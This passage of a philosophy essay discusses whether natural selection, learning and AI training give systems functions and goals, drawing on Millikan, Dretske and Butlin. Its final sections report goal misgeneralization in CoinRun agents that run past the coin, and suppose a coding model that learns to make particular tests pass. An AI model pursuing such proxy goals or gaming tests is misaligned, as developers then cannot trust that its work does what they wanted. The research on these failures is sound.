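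Papineau also contrasts desires with the signal that makes a frog snap at a fly. A desire for food can lead someone to the fridge, a shop or a friend's house, depending on what they believe, but the frog's signal leads only to snapping. He says we can treat the signal as part of a system for catching flies, for swallowing them or for digesting them, and that its meaning changes accordingly. If he is right, a frog's snapping has no single definite goal, however precisely we know the history of frogs.

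### When one selection process produces another

A taste for sweetness probably evolved because sweet foods gave our ancestors energy. Evolution also gave us the ability to learn by trial and error, which is arguably a selection process too. Suppose a child finds biscuits in a cupboard and learns to open it. Learning kept this behaviour because it led to something sweet, and would have kept it even if the biscuits had contained only an artificial sweetener.

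Evolution and learning select behaviour by different criteria. A taste for sweetness spreads through a population if the animals that have it leave more offspring, but a child repeats an action if it was rewarding. As long as sweet things contain sugar and sugar is scarce, both criteria favour much the same behaviour, so we might not notice the difference. Artificial sweeteners reveal it because a child finds them rewarding even though they don't provide the benefit that made the taste spread.

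Contraception separates functions from goals even more clearly. An article in Discover cites it, along with adoption and vows of celibacy, as evidence that people don't generally strive to spread their genes. Selection favoured sexual desire because it led to children, so a couple who use contraception because they want sex but not a child defeat one of the desire's functions. But nothing in either of them need be malfunctioning. Their desire leads to sex, their ability to plan leads them to a method that works, and they fully achieve their own goals.

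The conflict can also go the other way. In one of Papineau's examples of a belief that is useful because it is false, Cuthbert Coward wants above all to stay unhurt, even if it means losing a battle. If evolution has inclined him to believe that he won't get hurt, he may fight, which could improve his chances of leaving descendants but make him less likely to get what he wants.

*Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning*, a set of course notes, attributes to Millikan the view that people have many purposes, which may conflict, and that no clear line separates the purposes of the whole person from those of the person's parts. A blink has a purpose, as does a plan to move house, and some cases fall in between, such as smiling back at a stranger. But if there were no important difference between a whole person's purposes and those of the parts, it would be hard to explain why a heart,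 which has a purpose in Millikan's sense, doesn't pursue anything.

### Dretske's conditions and the image classifier

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) tries to explain the difference between having a function and having a goal by how a system learned to behave. He is interested in the simplest kind of agent, so he sets aside conscious plans and reflection on one's own motives. Glaciers affect their surroundings, but no standard applies to what they do. A standard applies to a heart because it has a function. Butlin thinks a further standard applies to an agent, because we can judge its actions by whether they help to achieve its goals.

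His starting point is Dretske, who defined action in terms of learning. An output of type B is an action, on this view, if a state of type R causes it and

(a) R-states correlate with some feature of the environment,

(b) the system has learned to produce B when it is in an R-state, and

(c) it learned this partly because of the correlation.

Suppose a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system already has a state that correlates with red pellets. Learning connects that state to pecking because pecking in that state brought the bird tasty food. Dretske would say that from then on, the bird pecks because it thinks there is a red pellet in front of it.

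Condition (b) excludes thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, because neither learns. Daniel Dennett asked why learning should be necessary, when evolution or a designer could set up the same connection between a state and a behaviour. Butlin accepts that this needs a fuller answer, but grants Dretske the requirement because he has a different objection.

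The objection is that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an artificial neural network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. For each training image, it gave every category a probability, and the training program adjusted the strengths of the network's internal connections (its weights) to make the correct label more probable. After many images, a certain pattern of activity inside AlexNet correlated with pictures of pandas and caused it to answer "panda". Training made the pattern cause this answer because of the correlation. So AlexNet meets all three conditions, although it doesn't seem to have any goals. Dretske wrote in 1993 that nothing artificial could be genuinely intelligent, because intelligence has to come from learning.

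If we called AlexNet a very simple agent, "agent" would mean little more than "thing that has learned to respond", and we would still need a word for the difference between AlexNet and the bird.

### Learning from rewards that come later

Engineers trained AlexNet by supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct answer for each input and the system's answer doesn't affect which input comes next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is only a number, called a reward, and the system's actions affect the situation it faces next. To do well, the system often has to do something unrewarding now to reach a situation where it can get larger rewards.

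Butlin's main example of reinforcement learning is DQN, a system that reached human-level performance on Atari video games in 2015. It received the pixels on the screen and chose among the moves open to a human player, and its reward was the change in the score. For each move, it estimated how much reward would follow in total, counting later rewards for less than immediate ones. Researchers write this estimate as Q(s, a), where s is the situation and a is the action. After each move, a system of this kind shifts its estimate in the direction of the temporal-difference error:

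R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward the system has just received, γ is the discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation. The error is positive when the reward and the prospects from the new situation are together better than the system estimated.

In a very small game, going right earns 5 points and ends the game. Going left earns nothing but leads to a room with a button that earns 10 points and ends the game. The discount is 0.9, every estimate starts at 0, and the system corrects each estimate by the whole error.

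| Estimates after | Going right | Going left | Pressing the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying each route once | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Going left a second time | 5 | 9 | 10 |

On the system's first visit to the left, its estimate of the button's value is still 0, so the error for going left is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. It then presses the button, and the estimate rises to 10. The second time it goes left, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and its estimate for going left becomes higher than its estimate for going right. If the discount were 0.4, going left would be worth only 4, and the system would choose the immediate 5.

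Learning is slower in real cases for two reasons. After trying each route once, the system estimates that going right is better, so it will correct this mistake only if it sometimes tries actions that look worse. Real systems also correct only part of the error each time, so they need many rounds to reach the same estimates.

After this training, the system goes left *because* going left leads to the button. Butlin thinks this is what AlexNet lacks. He proposes that a system is an agent if and only if

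(a) it produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning, and

(b) this process is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that information about how outputs lead from one input to another influences it, and that it has the function of increasing some kind of feedback over a whole series of interactions.

AlexNet fails (b) because its answers didn't affect which pictures came next, and its training method couldn't have used such effects even if there had been any.

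The temporal-difference method is only one way to meet (b). A program called R-Max learns what each action leads to and looks several steps ahead before it chooses. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems that look ahead this way can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. Another method, Monte Carlo control, keeps no record of which situation follows which. It plays many games, averages the total reward that came after each action, and favours the actions with the highest averages. Butlin counts this method too, because where an action leads still affects how much reward comes after it.

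### Features with functions and systems with goals

Butlin connects this account of agency with selected-effects functions by listing five elements that selection and learning share when they create standards of success.

| Element | Natural selection | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Something whose features persist or change | A population and its traits | A system and its dispositions or weights |
| An environment | The organisms' surroundings | Whatever the system interacts with |
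| Inputs | The conditions that face a new generation | What the system receives |
| Outputs | The effects of traits | What the system does |
| Feedback | How many offspring organisms have | Rewards or corrections |

A feature gets a function when feedback stabilises it, meaning that the feature persists because of its effects. For example, some of AlexNet's weights have the function of turning the panda pattern into the answer "panda", because training preserved them for doing that.

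A goal requires feedback to work in a more specific way. The system has to pick up information about what follows its outputs and be changed by it in ways that tend to bring more reward. We can then explain single outputs by what they contribute to reward over a series of interactions. Butlin attributes the goal to the whole system because only the whole system goes through those interactions. For example, some of DQN's weights might have the function of detecting a ball on the screen, but only DQN as a whole plays the game.

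The distinction is clear, but it may not separate learning from evolution. A carrot plant stores food in its root in its first year and uses it to flower in its second. Storing food produces no seeds in the first year. Selection favoured it because of the seeds that came later, much as Monte Carlo control favours an action because of the total reward that came after it. If Monte Carlo control is sensitive to instrumental value, selection among carrots seems to be as well. In that case, only the requirement of learning stops the carrot from being an agent, and Butlin took that requirement from Dretske without fully defending it.

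Butlin could answer that the function of a learning method is to increase reward, while natural selection has no function. He does say that forms of learning get functions from evolution or from designers. But then a system's goal depends on the function of the mechanism that shaped it. That makes goals similar to Millikan's derived functions, and the line between functions and goals less sharp than it first appears. Butlin says that someone should test the proposal on animals, plants and populations.

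### Bandits, mimics and Swampman

Some learners that seem to pursue rewards don't count as agents on this account. In a bandit problem, a system chooses repeatedly among several levers that give random rewards, some higher on average than others. It has to find the best lever, but pulling one never changes the situation it faces. Butlin concludes that systems built for such problems generally aren't agents, because their choices have no effects on later inputs that they could exploit.

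This is a little surprising, since a rat that pulls a lever for food in an unchanging cage faces much the same problem, and the rat is surely trying to get the food. Butlin can reply that the rat's way of learning would also work for longer sequences, even if this cage doesn't require them. By the same reasoning, a system with DQN's learning method would be an agent when it played the levers, but a program that only averaged the payouts would not, even if both pulled the same levers in the same order.

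Butlin also considers a mimic. Once a reinforcement learner has mastered a game, engineers could record what it does in every situation and train a second system on the recordings by supervised learning. The second system would make the same moves. Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its own learning was never sensitive to where the moves lead. Their usefulness explains the mimic's behaviour only by explaining why the recordings contain those moves. (He reaches the same verdict, for a similar reason, about language models trained only to predict the next word.)

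The difference between the two systems shows when the original makes a mistake. Suppose the original walks into a wall in one corner of the game and loses points. If the mimic does the same, it has done what its training rewarded. The move is a failure for the original but a success for the mimic, which fits the idea that a system's history sets the standard for judging what it does.

But the mimic is harder to dismiss on Millikan's definition of copying. If the original had learned to make a different move, the mimic would have made a different move too, so its moves appear to be copies of moves that were useful. Copies can inherit functions, as words do when a child learns them from her mother. If an engineer copied the original's weights onto another computer, most people would say that the new machine had the same goal as the old one, although it had learned nothing itself. Butlin would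 have to explain why copying the weights passes on a goal but copying the behaviour doesn't, or deny that either does.

Swampman is the clearest case of the problem, because he has no history at all. Butlin accepts that Swampman wouldn't be an agent when he first appeared, even as he walked to the fridge and took out the milk. He would presumably become one as he learned. For the same reason, a new reinforcement learner that still moves at random isn't yet an agent. Once it has finished learning, it remains an agent even if engineers switch its learning off.

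A drawback of this view is that we can't tell whether something has goals by examining it, however thoroughly, because two physically identical machines could differ in whether they have a goal. An account based on how a system reasons when it chooses would avoid this problem. Butlin objects that such an account would not easily distinguish DQN from AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output.

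Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, defends the dependence on history with an analogy. Suppose you can see one corner of a sheet of paper, and its marks resemble the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. You would expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of Stockholm only if you thought it was a map. Similarly, a few sensible-looking actions give us reason to expect more only if we think that selection, or something selection produced, made the creature rational. Millikan concludes that rationality doesn't depend only on how a creature is now disposed to behave.

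Her argument shows that history is good evidence of how something will behave, but not that history is part of what it is to have a goal. If the marks had got there by accident and we had checked every street, the sheet would still guide a visitor. With real systems, though, we usually observe only a small part of their behavior. A mimic trained on recordings of every situation would behave like the original everywhere, but one trained on a sample might match it in every test and then behave quite differently in a situation the recordings left out.

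## Whether training gives AI systems functions and objectives

It isn't much easier to say what the parts of a neural network are for than what the parts of a frog are for, even if functions depend on history and the network's history is better recorded. Engineers can save a copy of a network after every step of its training, while nobody watched selection shape the frog. But philosophers wrote their definitions of function with copying and selection in mind, and the usual way of training a network involves rather little of either.

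### How gradient descent changes a network

Engineers train most networks by gradient descent. The training program gives the network an example, measures the error in its output, and works out for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the error smaller. Then it shifts every weight a little in the better direction. Each weight *w* becomes

*w* − η × (slope of the error at *w*)

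where η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

Suppose a network has only one weight, *w*, and its error is (*w* − 3)², so the slope is 2(*w* − 3). If *w* starts at 1 and the learning rate η is 0.1, the weight moves to 1.4, then to 1.72, and so on towards 3. The program calculates from the slope that a higher weight would reduce the error. It never tries a network with a lower weight, such as 0.6, in competition with the one at 1.4.

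It isn't quite copying, either. If the weight had started at 2, it would have moved to 2.2 instead of 1.4, so the later value does depend on the earlier one. But the difference between the two histories shrinks by a fifth at each step, and after 20 steps only about a hundredth of it is left. A gene's descendants keep its peculiarities, whereas this weight ends up near 3 wherever it began. (Large networks can end up in different states from different starting points, so they keep more of their history than this.)

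Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat training as a form of artificial selection. Weights that reduce the error tend to persist, and on their view a configuration of weights has the function of doing whatever it did to reduce the error. They note that mutations are random while gradient descent moves weights towards lower error, but they think this doesn't matter, because either process gives us a standard for normal and abnormal performance. They are probably right that randomness doesn't matter, since a greyhound's legs would still be for running even if dog breeders could choose their mutations.

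The lack of rivals is a bigger problem, at least for Millikan, who says that selection must have favoured an item over something else. Buller's weak theory requires only that a trait helped to produce its successors, so it comes closer to fitting gradient descent. Millikan could instead appeal to derived functions. The training program has the function of producing whatever weights give correct outputs, much as the chameleon's skin mechanism has the function of producing whatever colour matches the background. It does this by strengthening particular connections, which therefore inherit its function. But the functions then ultimately come from the engineers who wanted correct outputs, not from anything resembling evolution.

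Garson requires a population whose members affect one another's chances. The 2025 paper *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* compares the random weights of an untrained network to a varied population, in which gradient descent amplifies useful patterns and weakens the rest. These patterns do affect each other, because once one recognises pandas well, little error on pandas remains for another to reduce. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that Nanda and his colleagues trained to add numbers that wrap round, like hours on a clock. It first memorised the examples, then developed a general method, and then lost the memorised answers, as though one solution had driven out another. But much of the time, every weight shifts slightly and no pattern displaces another. Garson says that strengthening a synapse in this way creates no new function.

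Shea's theory fits gradient descent most easily, because his task functions can come from learning. The image classifier AlexNet, for example, recognises pandas in many positions and lighting conditions because training corrected it until it could.

### Choosing networks and copying them

The other ways in which engineers shape AI systems involve more copying or more selection.

| Process | Millikan | Garson | Shea |
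|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on one network | Derived functions only | Only where patterns compete | Yes, through learning |
| Evolutionary algorithm | Yes | Yes | Yes, for robust outcomes |
| Developers keep one of several trained versions | Derived functions only | Yes | Yes, through design |
| Copying weights for deployment | Yes, if people make copies because earlier ones did well | Only if versions compete | No new function from copying alone |

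An evolutionary algorithm might test a hundred programs, keep the best ten, make ten slightly altered copies of each and start again. Later programs have their features because earlier ones had them, and each program's survival depends on how the others score. This is as clear a case of copying and selection as the clay crystals that evolve by copying their defects, and neither involves living things.

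When developers choose among trained versions, they keep one and discard the others, which is enough for a function on Garson's theory but not on a theory that requires copying. Selection *for* one property can also produce another. Elber-Dorozko's *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience* describes a model of vision that Yamins and his colleagues built in 2014. They compared several designs and kept the one that classified objects best. Its activity predicted nearly half of the variation in the responses of individual neurons in a monkey's visual cortex, although the researchers had selected it for classification and had not used any data about neurons in training it.

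Deploying a model copies its weights almost perfectly. If one weight in the original had been different, it would have been different in every copy, so the copies form a family in Millikan's sense. Copying alone doesn't give them a new function. But suppose a company runs ten thousand copies of a model because earlier copies answered customers' questions well, and retires an older model that answered them badly. The present copies then exist partly because their predecessors answered questions better than the older model did. Answering questions becomes one of their functions in the ordinary selected-effects sense, even if nobody had that use in mind during training.

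### What a text predictor keeps track of

Language models begin by learning to predict the next word of existing text. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that this training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the world, but they reply that doing so may be a good *means* of predicting text. For example, a model that has to continue a physics textbook will do better if it keeps track of the physics. If representing the world does help with prediction, training favours the parts of the model that do it, and representing the world is one of their functions.

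Their main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Li and colleagues. The researchers trained a language model on lists of moves from Othello, a game played on a board of 64 squares, without giving it the rules or describing the board. The model learned to suggest legal moves. The researchers then trained separate programs, called probes, to tell from the model's internal activity whether each square held a black piece, a white piece or no piece. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

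A successful probe doesn't prove much by itself, because the probe might be working out the position from a record of the moves. So the researchers also altered the activity that corresponded to particular squares, and the model began to produce moves that suited the altered board. They had also left a quarter of the possible openings out of its training, and the model played just as well in games that began with them. This is good evidence that the model uses its record of the board. Training would preserve such a record because the board determines which moves are legal.

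However, what people write depends on what they believe as well as on what is true. Suppose that 60 per cent of texts that name Australia's capital give it as Sydney and 40 per cent as Canberra. A perfect predictor of these texts would give "Sydney" a 60 per cent chance, so a connection that makes "Sydney" more likely is doing what training favoured it for. Training also favours connections that track the facts where writers usually get them right. The model may therefore have some parts whose function is to track the world and others whose function is to track popular mistakes about it, and its training history does not make the second kind defective.

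*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that language models' internal states can be about things outside text. It starts from a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, in which a very clever octopus taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the patterns in their messages, and eventually answers them itself. The octopus seems to mean nothing by "coconut", since it knows only which signals go with which.

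Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a camera wouldn't be enough to connect the octopus's words, or a language model's, to the world. Linking the word "dog" to a picture of a dog only links one internal state to another, and we would still have to explain what makes the second state about dogs. They think the right history can supply the missing connection, particularly when engineers fine-tune a model with human feedback. In this kind of training, people rate the model's answers, and reinforcement learning makes the highly rated ones more likely.

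This suggestion is promising because if raters mark down the answer "Sydney" for not being the capital, the facts about Australia help determine which connections survive. But those facts have an effect only through what the raters know. If most raters also think the capital is Sydney, human feedback will favour the same mistake that prediction did.

### Functions from deployment

If a company deploys a text predictor to answer questions and it answers "Sydney", the company will say that it has failed, even though it has done well judged only by its history of prediction. A 2026 conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, gives a theory on which the company is right. A system has the *deployment function* of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A part of the system has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's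 deployment function by doing F.

Suppose part of the model makes it repeat whatever most writers say. Most writers are right about most things, so this part usually helps the model answer questions correctly. Its deployment function is to help produce correct answers, and it fails at this when the question is about Australia, because most writers get the answer wrong. But training also favoured this part for repeating that mistake.

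The same conflict can arise with much simpler networks. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) describes an imaginary bank that uses a network to score loan applicants. Engineers trained the network to match the scores human assessors had given in millions of old cases, but the bank wants to know who is creditworthy. If the assessors were prejudiced, the network succeeds by the standard of its training when it repeats their prejudice, but it fails to give the bank accurate judgments of creditworthiness.

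The deployment theory also answers Hurshman's 2024 argument. A spring in a clock has a function because engineers put it there believing it would do a certain job. Engineers have no such beliefs about the individual parts of a large neural network, which took shape during training and which nobody fully understands. According to the abstract, Hurshman concludes that these parts have no functions that come from anyone's intentions.

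The reply in the abstract is that people can give a part a function without knowing about it. Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would last in seawater, and the minerals help it last by forming the plates. The reply seems right, but the example doesn't favour deployment functions over selected ones. If Roman builders reused the mixes that had lasted and abandoned those that had crumbled, then the minerals were also there because earlier plates had helped concrete last.

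The theory also probably has to appeal to history. It is supposed to allow for malfunction, which the abstract describes as a part's failure to make its "characteristic contribution". But a broken part, like the stopped heart, makes no contribution now, so we can identify its characteristic contribution only from what it, or others like it, did before.

Another difficulty is that people use one system for many things. If someone uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, then writing them is one of its deployment functions, and whatever makes it refuse interferes with that function. But the company that deployed the chatbot wants it to refuse. Perhaps the chatbot has different functions for different people, as a stone does when one person uses it as a doorstop and another as a weapon. This is more of a problem for a chatbot than for a stone if functions determine what a system's internal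 states represent, because the same states would then represent different things for different users.

The best argument for deployment functions is that people who study the insides of a model usually want to explain how its parts contribute to the work it does now, and how that work might go wrong. They are less interested in what training once rewarded. But the model's history can help explain these things too. Elber-Dorozko imagines a scientist who has never seen a light bulb, notices that it gives off heat, and tries to understand it by building a radiator. The radiator also heats the room, but she learns little from it about how the bulb produces heat, because the bulb's heat is a side effect of a design for producing light. Similarly, someone who knows that a chatbot began as a text predictor will expect it to go wrong where most writers do.

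Much of the dispute goes away if we allow that a connection can have both a function that training favoured it for and a function that the company wants it for. The connection that produced "Sydney" performed the first but not the second. Engineers who want to fix the model need to know both functions.

### Whether the theory assumes what it should explain

Even if training gives a network functions, it may not explain how the network came to represent anything. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, accepts that selection itself involves no representation. But on teleosemantic theories, a state has content only if it has the right kind of history and something uses it in the right way to guide behaviour. Wu asks where that use came from, since an explanation of the first representations that starts with a system already using its states as representations assumes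 what it is meant to explain. Wu does not object to teleosemantics as an account of *which* content a representation has.

One possible reply uses the Othello model, whose weights started out random. Suppose a pattern of activity happened to be slightly more common when a certain square was black, and happened to make one move slightly more likely. At first the pattern was only one cause among many, and nothing used it as a sign of anything. Training then strengthened both its link with the square and its effect on the move, because the two together reduced the error. The pattern's use and its content could have developed together, just as early hearts could give genes the function of building hearts without already having functions themselves.

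This doesn't fully meet Wu's two requirements. The system must use its states according to what they are about, not merely according to their place in a statistical pattern, and errors in those states must count as failures within the system's own organisation, not just in the eyes of an observer. A teleosemanticist can reject the second requirement if it means that the system has to register its mistakes. The frog's history makes snapping at a pellet a mistake, even if nothing in the frog registers it. The first requirement is harder to assess, because Wu doesn't say what a network that met it would do differently.

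### Language models after reinforcement learning

A system doesn't have a goal just because its parts have functions. On Butlin's account, having a goal also requires learning that is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning what an output leads to later. In 2022 Butlin argued that models like GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, were not agents and had no goals. During training, their predictions had no effect on which words came next. When people use such a model, each word it produces becomes part of its input, so planning ahead would be useful, but planning ahead never helped the model during training.

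Suppose a model can answer arithmetic questions in two ways. It is right 40 per cent of the time when it starts with the answer and 90 per cent of the time when it writes out the steps first. In the texts it learned from, 80 per cent of writers start with the answer. A pure predictor will also start with the answer 80 per cent of the time, even though it would be right more often if it wrote out the steps first.

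Now suppose engineers apply reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. At first the average reward is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5. Writing out the steps earns 0.4 more than average and starting with the answer earns 0.1 less, so training makes the model write out the steps more often. The model comes to produce those opening words *because* of what they lead to, which is the kind of explanation Butlin requires.

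Butlin mentions InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that engineers fine-tuned by reinforcement learning on people's ratings, but doesn't assess it separately. Whether it meets his criterion depends on what counts as one output. If each word is an output, the model qualifies, because every word changes the next input and the reward comes at the end. If the whole answer is one output, the model doesn't qualify, because it chooses once and receives a reward, like a program choosing among levers in a bandit problem. Butlin treats whole sentences as the outputs when he discusses translation programs.

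This difficulty mostly disappears with current models. Developers now use reinforcement learning extensively, including on tasks with many steps. A model might write a program, run it, read the error messages and try again, and receive a reward only if the program works. However we count its outputs, what it does early changes what it faces later, and training favours early steps that lead to later success. Butlin's criterion therefore implies that models trained this way are agents, although his 2022 verdict still holds for models that have only learned to predict.

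Current language models may be only partly agents. Butlin says that a system becomes an agent gradually, as the right kind of learning explains more of what it does. A current model's grammar probably still comes more from learning to predict text, while its habit of testing a program before handing it over may come more from learning through reward. A model that engineers train only to imitate transcripts of another model's work would not be an agent, for the same reason that the game-playing mimic is not.

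By contrast, Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, thinks that language models have no goals of their own because their goals come from users' prompts. Natural selection has given animals inner substitutes for itself, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. He says that language models, unlike animals, have no drive to keep themselves going. He may be right about that, but a system can have a goal without a drive to survive. Reinforcement learning can also give a system dispositions that did not come from any prompt. The clearest examples come from simple games, in which there are no prompts.

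### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The player starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Collecting the coin is the only way to earn a reward, according to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end.

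*CoinRun* (2023) gives figures from a later repetition. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a program that cycled randomly between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50 per cent, just by bumping into it. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding lava and monsters, not because it was seeking coins. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

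Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in other games.

| Game | What earned a reward | What usually went with it | What the agent did when they came apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Getting the coin | The right-hand end | Ran right |
| Maze with cheese | Reaching the cheese | The top right corner | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a yellow line | Reaching the line | The colour yellow | Chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time |
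| Keys and chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys, which were scarce | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

It is easy to confuse what training rewarded in CoinRun with what the agent's behaviour tracked or what the designers wanted. Training rewarded getting the coin, but the agent's behaviour tracked the way to the right. Langosco and colleagues considered whether it might be heading for the wall instead, but their further tests supported "move right". The part of the system that estimated future rewards had learned something different, to do with location, so different parts of one agent can track different things. The people who made the game wanted players to get the coin, whereas Langosco and colleagues wanted to show that an agent can learn the wrong goal, so they were hoping for an agent that ran past the coin. If functions came from what people use a system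 for, this agent would have performed its function by running past the coin.

Langosco and colleagues say that the agent keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong goal. They mention evolution only as an analogy, comparing the agent to people who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. Philosophers of function don't seem to have discussed the case. Fourie cites it in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (2025), but he relies on Aristotle, not on selection. He thinks that people impose ends on an AI system through design, training and deployment, as they give a bed the end of being slept on. He also thinks that other goal-like behaviour can arise when these influences happen to interact.

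If we apply the selected-effects theory ourselves, we would naturally first say that the function of running right was to get the coin. If the designers had kept the wall but removed the coin, running right would have earned no reward and training would not have favoured it. An agent that runs past the coin is then like the dark moth on a pale tree. Nothing in it is broken, but its surroundings have changed and its behaviour no longer performs its function. Butlin's account gives a similar answer, since he explains an agent's actions by their contribution to reward. On that view, the agent has the right goal but fails to achieve it.

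However, selected-effects theorists also have an argument for the opposite answer. Neander and Papineau identify a part's specific function as the effect whose absence would show that this part, rather than something else, had failed. If the agent reaches the right-hand end and finds no coin, its disposition to run right has still worked, because only the level has changed. By this test, the function of running right is to reach the end, which is consistent with Langosco and colleagues' view that the agent succeeds at the wrong goal.

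The second answer is much more useful for predicting what the agent will do. It also fits how we describe people, since we say that someone who wants something sweet can get it from an artificial sweetener. But that person can look for sweet things in many places and can tell when they have found one. The CoinRun agent steers round obstacles, but no one has shown it to be much more flexible than that. It may be better described as having a habit of going right than as wanting to reach the right-hand side.

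Selection also can't explain why the agent learned to run right *rather than* to seek coins. As long as the coin was always at the end, an agent that did either equally well would earn the same reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that running right was easier to learn. Similarly, in biology, the way animals develop sometimes explains a trait that selection doesn't.

When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents became much better at going for it. We estimate that this earned them little extra reward. The coin is worth 10 points. If an agent that ignored it still bumped into it in about 55 per cent of the altered levels, and otherwise played perfectly, it would average 10 × (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.55), or about 9.9 points, compared with 10 for a perfect coin-seeker. As with the zebras' stripes, a small but consistent advantage can have a large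 effect over many repetitions. Shah and colleagues report in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for their agent to learn to find coins anywhere. In the maze, though, agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

Language models can raise the same problem. Suppose engineers reward a model whenever the program it writes passes a set of tests. They want programs that work, but they reward passing the tests, and the model may have learned to look for whatever makes these particular tests pass. As long as only working programs pass, all three aims lead to the same result. To find out which one the model has learned, the engineers would have to give it a task on which the aims lead to different results, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin.
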